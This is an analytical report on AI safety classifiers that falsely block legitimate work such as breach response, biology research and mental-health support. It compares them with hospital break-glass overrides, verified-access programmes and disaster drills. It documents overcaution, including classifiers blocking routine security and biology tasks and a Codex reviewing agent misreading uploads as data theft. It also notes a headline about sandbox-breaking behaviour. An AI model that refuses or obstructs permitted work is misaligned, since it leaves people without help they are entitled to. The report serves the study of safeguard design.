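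Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, but also decided to let everyone use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. False positives fell below the level at Fable 5's launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The model also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. That result comes from Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, so it is weak evidence of how often Fable's classifiers block legitimate requests.

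Anthropic's billing rules give a rough ranking of its classifiers by false-positive rate. As of September, the company charged for requests blocked before any output by its classifiers for biology, AI development and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). Anthropic explained that its false-positive rates were lowest in those categories. Cybersecurity isn't among them, so incident responders must have been working in a field with a higher rate, even by the company's own definition of a false positive.

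Anthropic announced the current version in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing in Anthropic's chat, coding and office tools, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%, biology blocks by about 40%, and total blocks by about 55%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and most biology research.

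These three percentages also show roughly what the earlier blocks were about. If c is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and all the rest concerned biology, then

60c + 40(1 − c) = 55, so c = 0.75.

Cybersecurity would then account for about three quarters of the blocks. The percentages are rounded and the calculation leaves out the smaller categories, so the true share could easily be two thirds or four fifths.

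If Fable 5.1 kept the August classifier and the two tests covered similar traffic, the two reductions together cut biology blocks to about 9% of their original level (first to 15%, then to 60% of that). This suggests that much of the original blocking was avoidable with a few months' work. But Anthropic hasn't given an absolute rate for either reduction, so 9% of the original level could still mean many blocks for a biologist.

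A count of blocks doesn't show how much worse the work became. Anthropic can measure that because it sells one model with two sets of safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The models differ only in their safeguards, and paddo reports that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A team doing ordinary system repairs in an outage might see a similar drop in performance, even with fallback working as intended.

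OpenAI doesn't seem to have published comparable rates for GPT-6.2 or its recent predecessors. Most of the public evidence about false blocks on its models comes from users.

### Why the counts are hard to interpret

Suppose 5% of sessions involve a fallback to a weaker model and each session has 20 requests. If the classifier flags one request in each affected session and the user switches straight back, the weaker model answers 0.25% of all requests. If it flags the first request and the session stays on the weaker model, as it does by default in Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers 5% of all requests, although the session rate is the same.

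An average can also be low when one profession can't use the model at all. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions, and fallbacks occurred in all of their sessions and 4% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be 4.96%. Anthropic's figure of "less than 5%" would still be accurate.

Anthropic's count of fallbacks includes correct blocks, such as when people try to build exploits or companies try to copy the model, as well as mistaken ones, such as when students ask about cells. A drop in fallbacks could therefore mean that the classifier improved, that it missed more misuse, or that an attacker moved elsewhere.

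The number of blocked requests also falls when users give up. If 1,000 biologists each send ten requests a day and a classifier blocks 90% of them, it blocks 9,000 requests a day. If 800 of the biologists then leave for another company's model, blocks fall by 80% to 1,800, although the classifier hasn't changed. Companies can avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests, but only if those requests come from before the biologists left.

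### What users reported about Fable 5

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session in Anthropic's coding tool. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which summarises reporting by The Register, includes his bug report. Because Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, something the software added automatically may have triggered the switch, in which case rewording his message would probably not have prevented it.

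The headline combines two separate facts. Anthropic's 5% figure covered all fallbacks across all sessions, not greetings specifically. Famulare's rate was close to 100%, which is compatible with a low average.

The Executive Brief also cites an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard, and a complaint about help with a security architect's résumé. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. These people noticed a problem and chose to post about it, and journalists picked some of the posts. The posts often contain enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce a failure but, like incident reports, they don't show how often failures occur.

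Users can also misjudge the cause. When Fable 5 returned in July, many concluded that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. Paddo reports that an outside tester soon found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A company that counted only complaints mentioning safeguards would have missed most of these.

### Complaints about Codex

Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that users of Codex, OpenAI's AI tool for programmers, filed at least ten substantive complaints about false blocks on its public issue tracker between April and July 2026. He gives issue numbers for eight of them. The complaints involve system administration, government work, internal documentation and defending the users' own systems. When its cybersecurity classifier was triggered, Codex could pass the work to an older model, or hide the answer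 and warn that it had flagged the account. One user said a false block had also stopped their application for verified access.

Everyone in this sample had an account on the tracker, recognised the block and reported it, and Vaughan then selected the cases. The complaints are still fairly good evidence about which kinds of legitimate work can set off the classifier, but weaker evidence about why. Vaughan blames particular words, such as "token" and "payload", but users see only the block and have to guess its cause. In Campbell and colleagues' competition data, a request's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than alarming words did.

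The clearest episode involved a different safeguard, Guardian, a reviewing agent in Codex that follows written instructions to decide whether the main agent's next action is safe. OpenAI changed those instructions on 9 July. According to Vaughan, Guardian then began treating ordinary uploads to a developer's own private code store as data theft. He adds, without citing a report, that it also mistook routine replacement of passwords and keys for an attempt to steal them, which would be damaging during a breach. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. In the release note that Vaughan quotes, the company confirmed that it had rolled back "a prompting regression" but did not give the number of people affected.

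A silent trial would very likely have exposed the problem with uploads within hours, because programmers upload code constantly. The episode also shows that a monthly average can hide a short period of heavy blocking. If a safeguard blocks 20% of legitimate actions for four days and 0.5% for the other 27, the average for the month is about 3%, but someone whose emergency falls within those four days faces a 20% block rate. The Hugging Face attack, which had no known connection with Codex, occurred on almost exactly the same dates as the Codex problem.

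### People seeking mental health support

Software companies can count how often a classifier stops a request, but they know much less about what happens to the person afterwards. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this among people who use AI models for mental health support.

The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. All participants were volunteers in the United States who received a small payment, and some were recruited through Reddit. Of the 32 users, 13 (41%) had experienced a refusal. This is not a reliable estimate of the general rate, because someone with a memorable refusal has more reason to join a study about refusals.

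The survey asked participants to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. The samples were small and the ratings varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came mainly from news stories and Reddit posts, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge over-represent bad experiences.

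The interviews are more informative. One man mentioned to the model that a single drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young, and he found its advice to see a doctor infantilising. Another user switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's records might show only that the conversation ended. A third user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could at least recognise a blunt refusal. Gentle changes of subject would also be harder for a company to count, since no error code marks them.

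The study also suggests that it is hard to label a sample of blocks as right or wrong. One man was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, so the label would have depended on when a reviewer asked him. Professionals generally supported sending people to human care, but some users said they couldn't afford it, couldn't reach it or feared that a crisis line would send the police. A clinician might therefore label a referral correct even though the user got no help.

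Tang and colleagues note that a California law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines, and to report on how they use their protocols for doing so. Companies could easily count referrals, but the count wouldn't show whether anyone called. To find out, a company would have to follow up with users, which some participants wanted and others might find intrusive.

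### Logs that customers keep

An organisation that audits its own refusals, as Cisco Talos recommends, knows who sent each request and why, so it can label false blocks much more reliably than the provider's reviewers can.

A useful log would record more than the number of refusals. For each request, it would include the time, the task, the model the analyst asked for and the model that answered. After a block, it would also include any reason the provider gave, what the analyst tried next, and how long it took to get a usable answer from any source. Developers using Fable 5 can collect some of this automatically, because Anthropic publishes a guide to what a classifier block looks like in its interface. The analyst has to enter the rest, which should ideally take a few seconds because analysts are unlikely to complete a long form during a breach.

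The log should record how long each refusal delayed the user, as well as the number of refusals. Cisco Talos writes that "every refusal during a live incident multiplies by zero", but a refusal does little harm if another model gives a good answer ten seconds later.

Small organisations will have trouble measuring low false-block rates. If a team sends 300 requests and none is blocked, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no blocks about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team could learn more by keeping material from old incidents and sending the same set to the model every week. Cisco Talos warns that providers often update models without telling customers, and a weekly test could reveal a change like the one to Guardian before an emergency did. Telling the provider first would be wise, because a regular batch of attack logs could get the account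 flagged.

Even a careful log omits the requests that analysts have learned not to send. If the model refused an analyst's malware questions in June, the analyst may have stopped asking by September, which would make the team's refusal rate look better. A manager can find these requests only by asking analysts what they no longer use the model for.

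## Records of emergency overrides: hospitals and verified access to AI models

Hospitals have been recording false blocks for at least twenty years. Many let a doctor or nurse who is blocked from a patient's record open it anyway by giving a reason. The system logs the reason, who the person is and which record they wanted. AI companies seldom learn this much about a false block, because most blocked users can only reword the request, complain or leave.

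An emergency override, or "break-glass" access, is a logged route past a normal control. The term "break-glass" comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Instead of overrides, AI companies have mostly chosen verified-access programmes, which approve users in advance.

### How a hospital override works

*Epic's Break the Glass function* (Alley, 2023) describes the override at Salem Health, an American hospital group. Staff who try to open the record of a confidential patient or a colleague see a prompt. Once they attest that they need the record and choose a reason, it opens. For a confidential patient, the prompt does not reappear for the next seven days. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), some hospitals also ask for extra proof of identity and have a security or compliance officer track every use. Nobody has to approve the request at the time.

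Australia and Norway have similar arrangements. Australians can put an access code on their My Health Record, a national online summary of their medical history. A clinician may bypass the code if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's life or health and they can't practicably get the patient's consent. The override lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system. Norway's health-sector code, summarised in *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, lets hospitals allow staff to grant themselves access in an emergency. Staff must document why, and the hospital must follow up each case as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure that someone has to explain.

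In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. Hospitals choose the design, so a break-glass prompt is only one way to comply. The law also requires audit logs, which, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), show who opened a patient's record, what they did and when. A break-glass prompt adds the reason for the override, which reviewers need to tell a false block from snooping.

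### Overrides as part of the daily routine

In the classic study, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Rostad and Edsberg examined the logs of a hospital whose staff relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Nobody could audit the logs for misuse, because they were too long and many of the stated reasons were uninformative.

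Rostad later counted overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway over one month, and a master's thesis by Hystad (2014), *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, reports the figures. The hospitals had two kinds of override, a general one for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't foreseen and a stricter one for emergencies. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of the times they opened a record, and the emergency override 67 times, or about one in every 800 overrides.

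That difference largely determines whether review is possible. If we assume, for illustration, that each case takes a reviewer two minutes, the general overrides would take about 1,800 hours a month to review and the emergency ones just over two hours. A Norwegian simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, found that a large hospital couldn't feasibly check every override, and that checking even a few percent would be a very big job.

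Hystad obtained two months of override records from Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, for August and September 2013.

| Stated reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
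| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of these overrides look like routine administration. Secretaries averaged about 20 each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. If the stated reasons are accurate, the hospital could have avoided nearly a third of its overrides by giving quality-assurance staff ordinary access to the records they check.

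The recorded reasons may not be accurate, though. At another Norwegian hospital, Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the override didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. The staff Hystad consulted complained that too few of the listed reasons matched their real ones. Some of the 10,031 recorded quality checks may therefore have been other work, labelled with whichever reason was easiest to select. An AI company that offered an override with a drop-down menu of reasons could expect the same problem, and would do well to compare a sample of requests with the reasons given.

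The 17% is a reasonable first estimate of the false-block rate per record opening, but it includes snooping and leaves out staff who gave up. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that gives some idea of how common both are. Of those surveyed, 17.6% admitted to having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason, and 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them from doing tasks.

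The override rate also depends on the unit counted. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of the field, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had used self-authorised access on about half of 100,000 patient records. A record counts towards that half even if staff opened it a hundred times normally and once by override, so this figure and the 17% could easily describe the same hospital.

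Very frequent overrides are good evidence that the normal rule is wrong. The AMA drew this conclusion about hospitals that require a break-glass reason to open any employee's record. Its guidance, *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, advises them to restrict only the records of employees who ask for it. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommends the more ambitious change of basing access on the patient's course of treatment instead of the hospital's organisation chart.

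But a hospital can also reduce overrides by letting all staff open all records. Sørlandet adopted a system closer to Rostad's recommendation in 2012, and gave staff wider ordinary access than it had wanted, partly because staff found frequent overrides cumbersome. A drop in overrides can therefore mean that the access rule fits the work better or that it protects less. A drop in Anthropic's fallbacks is ambiguous in the same way. To tell which explanation is right, a hospital would also have to check how many records staff can now open but don't need.

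### Overrides that nobody reviews

Use of the emergency override in Australia's centralized health database rose from 80 times in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, according to a report by the national audit office (ANAO) quoted in PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. ANAO found that the agency running the database couldn't assure itself that every use had respected patients' privacy.

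Only 8.2% of overrides opened a record whose owner had set access controls, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020). In the other 92% there was no patient restriction to override. PortSwigger counts only the 8.2% as intended use and reports that staff were widely misusing the override. Many of the clinicians in the other cases had probably misunderstood the button, though the figure doesn't rule out snooping. The agency had written to some healthcare providers to ask about the circumstances, but had taken no further steps over possible breaches of privacy.

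The privacy regulator, OAIC, later surveyed general practices and pharmacies that, according to the agency's logs, had used emergency access in 2022. Of those that replied, 65% said they hadn't used it. Only 28% said they made a record of each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a policy on keeping such records, almost half admitted that they didn't keep them. Sixty-five respondents gave the patient's consent as one of their reasons for using the override, although the override is meant for emergencies in which they can't get consent.

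The central log was fairly complete, because the system notifies the agency automatically. But the agency didn't know why each clinician had used the override, and the clinics, which should have known, mostly hadn't recorded the reason. An AI company could likewise count every override but would depend on the customer to explain each one.

A rough calculation shows how much protection review adds. Suppose a hospital reviews a random share r of overrides, and a reviewer recognises misuse with probability d. Someone who keeps misusing the override will do so, on average,

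1 / (r × d) times,

counting the time a reviewer catches them. If the hospital reviews 1% of overrides and reviewers recognise half of the misuse they see, that is 200 times. If it reviews all of them, it is twice. If it reviews none, the misuse never comes to light this way, and the prompt protects records only from people who are afraid that somebody might look.

Software can greatly reduce the work of reviewing access records. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, wrote a program that searches a hospital's database for a link between the patient and the person who opened the record, such as an appointment. It explained over 94% of accesses at the University of Michigan Health System. The program would probably explain a smaller share of overrides, which happen mostly when the expected link is missing. A link also doesn't prove a good motive, since a nurse may open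 the record of a patient on their own ward out of curiosity.

Hystad describes a pilot in Oslo that searched for unusual behaviour instead. Software scored about 7.3 million record look-ups, gave 150 an especially high score, and left managers with 29 to follow up. That is a manageable workload, but without a separate check of low-scoring look-ups, nobody could say how much misuse the software missed. Review can also be fast. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a 2018 trial at an American medical centre in which a monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission, and about half received an emailed warning that same night.

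Monitoring can also deter honest staff. In the survey of 395 Norwegian health workers, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show it. In a later survey of 264, 14.7% agreed at least partly with a similar statement. Some of the people Hystad consulted said that having to justify access made them feel mistrusted, as if they were doing something illegal. Security teams may react the same way if they believe that using an AI company's override could get their account flagged. AI companies should therefore record honest mistakes in using an override without punishing them, or some legitimate users will avoid the override and stay blocked.

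### What verified-access programmes offer

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model for cybersecurity so far. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may be planning to fix them or to break into a system. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the company relies on evidence about who the user is.

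The programme began with two levels. Users doing potentially high-risk security work could get trusted access, which depends on identity and trust. Security researchers and teams that needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI still requires users with trusted access to follow its usage policies, and it prohibits stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

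None of those bans should stop an honest breach investigator, but they are hard to apply because a request to explain how a piece of malware works can look a lot like a request to improve it. Even after OpenAI has approved a user and knows who is asking, its systems still have to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes its terms from an applicant's perspective. The writer, a senior product engineer, had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a problem with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to submit an identity card or passport and wait several business days for a decision, with no guarantee of approval. He would also have lost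 any exemption from Anthropic's storage of customer data.

He objected to all of these terms and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union. The post is one angry person's account, and his suggestion that Anthropic wants to provoke regulation that would keep out competitors is speculation. His practical objections are stronger, because the work was routine maintenance that many small companies do without a security team, and those companies are unlikely to apply for special status before fixing one line of code.

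The data term matters more in a breach because an attack log may contain passwords and keys that still work, and a copy on an AI company's servers is one more copy to protect. Hugging Face avoided this by running its own model. But Anthropic can't review how an approved user behaved if it keeps no record. Review probably requires some storage, but the company could keep logs only briefly and let customers remove working credentials before sending a log.

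### Why the programmes didn't help Hugging Face

OpenAI's verified-access programme had been running for five months when Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued in July that no leading AI company offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. She made the argument after commercial models had refused to analyse Hugging Face's breach. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports her view and notes that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme after the breach.

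Kelley's statement is too broad if it means that no such programmes existed, but much more defensible if it means that a team already in the middle of an incident could not get verified in time. The team may have lacked prior enrolment, a fast decision, or permission for the kind of work it needed to do.

Hugging Face evidently hadn't enrolled in OpenAI's verified access program, since OpenAI admitted it afterwards. The models it named as refusing its requests were Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether it had ever applied to Anthropic. As an AI company with its own security team, Hugging Face had more reason than most to sign up. If it hadn't, a hospital or a town council probably won't have either. Applying takes time and requires personal documents, and the benefit is help in an emergency that may never come.

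Speed matters because so few organisations enrol in advance. If Hugging Face's team had applied on the Saturday of the break-in and waited two business days, it would have received an answer on Tuesday, a day after the intruder lost access. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that a company can move quickly when it wants to. But OpenAI's own models had caused the breach, and a stranger asking for help on a Saturday night couldn't expect the same attention.

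Permission is the hardest of the three to judge. OpenAI's announcement mostly discusses finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which is different from analysing an attacker's working tools. With relaxed classifiers, an enrolled team might have got further than Hugging Face did but still met some trained refusals.

The best explanation is probably that Hugging Face had not enrolled beforehand, and that this mattered so much because approval was slow. If so, making the approved model more permissive would help existing members but not an organisation in Hugging Face's position, which would need either a much simpler way to enrol before an incident or a way to get access during one.

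### Approval before and review after

The hospital override and the verified-access programme place the decision at different times.

| | Hospital override | Verified-access programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The user, when the need arises | The company, beforehand |
| Wait in an emergency | Seconds | None for members; possibly days for others |
| Main check on misuse | Review and discipline afterwards | Identity check, monitoring and continuing bans |
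| Typical failure | Nobody reviews it | The people who need it never enrolled |

Hospitals also check people in advance, which narrows the contrast with verified access to AI models. Only someone with a staff account can use the break-the-glass override, and the hospital already knows their name, job and manager. Many staff could also lose a professional licence for misusing it. The hospital doesn't need to approve each emergency request because it has already approved the person. An AI company that let any anonymous account declare an emergency would have a similar override prompt but no employment contract with the user.

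Granting access first and reviewing it later also suits hospitals because a snooping clinician usually looks at one record at a time, though the damage to a patient's privacy can be serious and lasting. Someone with a working exploit can copy it, sell it and use it against thousands of organisations before any review begins. Later review therefore seems much better suited to requests to explain an attack log than to requests for new attack code.

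An AI company could combine the two approaches. It would verify an organisation's identity once, with a check simple enough that ordinary businesses would complete it. Verification alone would not give the organisation a more permissive model, but in an emergency a named employee could state a reason and immediately unlock a limited kind of help. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar limit for health records. Its system would infer the type of emergency from evidence, then issue a digitally signed token specifying which records the clinician can see and for how long. A version for breach investigators might allow only log analysis, for three days.

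At Sørlandet, override access lasted one day, and some staff complained about having to renew it. A limit of five or seven days, as in Australia and at Salem Health, is more convenient but gives a thief more time to use a stolen login. For a breach, a short limit with easy renewal is probably better, because each renewal gives the company another chance to notice something odd.

Such a scheme would also produce better data on false blocks than the methods AI companies use now. Each override record would identify the organisation, its stated reason and the time, and a later review would establish whether the request was legitimate. If 90% of overrides were for legitimate log analysis, the company would have good grounds to let verified organisations do that work without an override. The company would have to staff the reviews to learn anything from the records, and Australia's experience suggests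 that organisations are most likely to neglect this part of the scheme.

### OpenMined's proposal for verifiable claims

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, has proposed a way to verify the request as well as the person. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider refused to analyse the logs because it couldn't check where they came from, even though the model was capable of the work. Under the proposal, a customer would attach claims the provider can verify about who is asking, whose systems the logs came from and what the analysis is for. The provider could then grant a narrow exception for that request and leave its safeguards in place for everyone else.

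A digital signature is hard to forge without the key, so it improves on typing "I am authorised" into a prompt. A model can't check that claim, and making it didn't seem to help the students in Campbell and colleagues' competition data. The proposal would also help reviewers, who would no longer have to guess from the text whether a block was a mistake.

The three claims aren't equally easy to verify, however. An organisation can prove its identity with a certificate, as websites do. It can have its servers sign their logs as they write them, which shows where a log came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature can't prove what someone intends to do with an answer, but it can show who made the promise, so that the provider knows whom to hold responsible. OpenMined is still testing the wider framework that includes this proposal, and uses the breach partly to argue for that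 framework.

Stolen credentials are the most serious objection. An intruder who had collected credentials, as the one at Hugging Face did, might be able to sign a request from the victim's own machines. Every claim about identity and origin would then pass verification, because the logs would be genuine. Moving the signing key to a physical device held by the response team would make this harder. The provider could also alert a second named person whenever someone uses the exception, and that alert might be the first sign of an intrusion.

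An attacker could also stage an emergency by registering a company, attacking its servers and submitting the authentic logs. They would gain less if the exception covered only explaining material already in the log, since they would mostly be asking about their own tools. They might still learn why an exploit had failed, so the provider would have to watch for customers who suffer a suspicious number of breaches. A company with a long history and many employees would be harder to fake, but a rule that favoured such companies would also shut out honest new ones.

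Small organisations would have trouble with the scheme even if nobody abused it. Before an attack, they would need certificates, signed logs and someone who knows how to use them. The Australian survey is discouraging, since most of the clinics and pharmacies that replied didn't know they had used an emergency function built into their software. Most small organisations that suffer a breach call in a specialist firm anyway, so a provider or a national cybersecurity agency could verify a few hundred such firms and let them vouch for their clients. Village clinics could then use the exception at very little cost to themselves. But each firm would become a valuable target, because a thief with its key could declare emergencies on behalf of all its clients.

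## Drills on working systems: Google, Meta and public emergency exercises

An emergency override can fail the first time someone needs it, for example because the staff on duty don't know it exists or because it depends on the system that has just broken. Reading the procedure often doesn't reveal such faults, so some organisations rehearse emergencies on working systems.

### Google's password manager and the locked safe

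On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password on the company's commuter buses had changed. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe the incident in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book about Google's engineering. Employees rushed to look up the password in an internal password manager that engineers had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The traffic overwhelmed the main copy of the service, then moved to the backup copy, which failed in the same way. An automatic alert reached an on-call engineer who had no experience of fixing the service, because it had run for five years without an outage.

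The engineer tried to restart it, but that required one of the smart cards that Google kept in safes. Staff in Australia couldn't open their safe because the combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of another safe, but the card from it produced an error and the service wouldn't start. The Australians then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, but their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team realised that a green light on the card reader didn't mean that the card was the right way round. They turned it over and the service restarted.

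The safe protected the card from thieves, and the password manager was a sensible place to store the combination. Together, these precautions locked out the people responsible for repairs, and the team got its first card only because one person remembered the combination.

Someone tracing the steps on paper might have noticed that the combination was kept in the wrong place, but probably not that the green light was misleading. A rehearsal would have revealed that the light was misleading, but it could easily have missed the problem with the combination, because staff practising while the password manager was still running would have looked up the combination there and opened the safe. A useful drill therefore has to make unavailable whatever the real emergency would. For example, a security team that keeps its AI provider's emergency contact details in its account with that provider should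 practise with the account suspended.

### How Google chooses, limits and stops its tests

Google's engineers had founded a programme to find such faults, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The programme evidently hadn't exposed the password manager's problems by 2012, perhaps because people mostly test systems they already consider important.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes DiRT as an annual, multi-day event that requires the work of hundreds of staff. They deliberately break live systems and stop some experts and leaders from helping, to find out whether everyone else can manage.

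The programme started small, with tests written by the teams behind Google's major public services. These tests had to be safe, and some were not very useful. Later the organisers shut down the main servers for the company's source code and found that several critical functions relied on them and had no copy elsewhere. They then simulated an earthquake near headquarters by taking down a data centre. Krishnan recommends that teams test routine failures all year and save the big event for complicated failures that involve several teams, since everyone needed to fix the damage is available during the event.

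To limit the risk, Google has specialists from different teams review every test and requires a plan for undoing each one. A new kind of test may run first in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, although differences between the copy and the real system may make the result less realistic. During the event, staff in a command centre monitor all the tests and reverse any that go wrong. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), an attendee's notes from a workshop, lists further rules: real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff clearly label messages about the drill, and no test may affect users outside the company.

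Google hasn't always kept to that last rule. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. The risk is hard to avoid because the hidden dependencies a live test can reveal can also spread the disruption to other systems. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that was supposed to block access to just one database out of a hundred, to find out what depended on it. The test exposed several unexpected dependencies.

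A team that already knows its service would fail a test can declare it failed and skip the test, but no team can skip by declaring that its service would pass. Letting teams skip avoids pointless outages, but the failure rate among tested services then understates the overall rate. Suppose 20 of 100 services skip the test and 8 of the other 80 fail. The failure rate among tested services is 10%, but 28 of the 100 services would fail in a real disaster. An AI exercise that excused the teams already known to be blocked would understate the problem in the same way.

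### What the tests found about access and approvals

During the simulated earthquake, some teams tried to keep their services running by moving them to their workstations. The organisers then disconnected the headquarters campus, since a real earthquake would have hit it too. The loss of the data centre had also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

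The software that tracked internal approvals did better, because it switched over to another site as planned. But all the critical approvers were at headquarters and out of reach, and only they could appoint other approvers, so nobody could get anything approved. A purely technical test would have counted the switch as a success.

Another test simulated a long power cut at a data centre, whose staff had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators without the usual approval from headquarters. Google had written an emergency spending procedure for this, but the staff didn't know where it was. They found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. An evaluator who checked only whether the fuel could be bought would have counted this as a success. Incident responders blocked by one AI service might similarly paste an attack log full of working passwords into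 any other service that accepted it.

Google also tested its plan for an emergency conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and dialled the right number. More than 100 people found it the next time, and Google learned that the line could hold just 40. No one could have discovered this limit until more people were able to find the plan. Similarly, a single drill may show that nobody can find an AI provider's emergency contact, but not whether that contact can handle many callers.

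Google's test of its own break-glass access is the most relevant to overrides. *Disaster Planning*, a chapter by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues in the same book as the password-manager story, describes how engineers practised getting into the company's networks with emergency credentials, as they would have to if the normal access-control services were down. The team that watches for intruders also took part, and confirmed that the emergency access had set off the correct alert and that the request was legitimate. The drill therefore tested whether engineers could get in and whether misuse would be noticed. Hospital overrides often lack the second check because nobody reviews them. The chapter gives no times for this test, although it recommends measuring how long each stage of a response takes.

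### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. According to @Scale's *Overview of Monitoring at Meta*, the work drained the traffic from every backbone router at once, which disconnected the data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down almost immediately. Richard (2022) reports in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours and also affected the internal tools that Meta's engineers use every day.

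With no working network, the engineers struggled to connect to the data centres remotely, so some went in person. Rootly, a company that sells incident management software, quotes Facebook's explanation that the buildings "are designed with high levels of physical and system security in mind". Rootly says that repairs were difficult even on site and assumes that access controls were the reason. Facebook's own engineering account, *More details about October 4 outage* (2021), supports that view. It says the company had worked hard to prevent unauthorised access, and that these protections slowed its own staff as they tried to recover from a mistake rather than an attack. The account doesn't say how much of the six-hour outage was due to these protections.

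Facebook had been rehearsing large failures for years. AIwire (2016) reports that the company set up a team called Project Storm in 2014. The team started with small shutdowns and later simulated the loss of a data centre, which required the other data centres to absorb its traffic instantly. The practice seems to have helped, because once the network was back, services returned fairly quickly with no further systemwide failures. But Facebook had never run a drill in which the whole backbone went down.

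That omission mattered because losing one data centre leaves the others, the network between them and most of the repair tools intact, so engineers can usually respond from their desks. When the backbone failed, they had to get through the physical and technical barriers around the equipment, which the earlier drills had given them little reason to practise. Facebook said after the outage that it would look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone. By 2023, according to @Scale (2023), it was running "Power Storms", which stop an entire region, power down its servers and then restore them. These drills test recovery much more thoroughly, although they still leave the other regions running.

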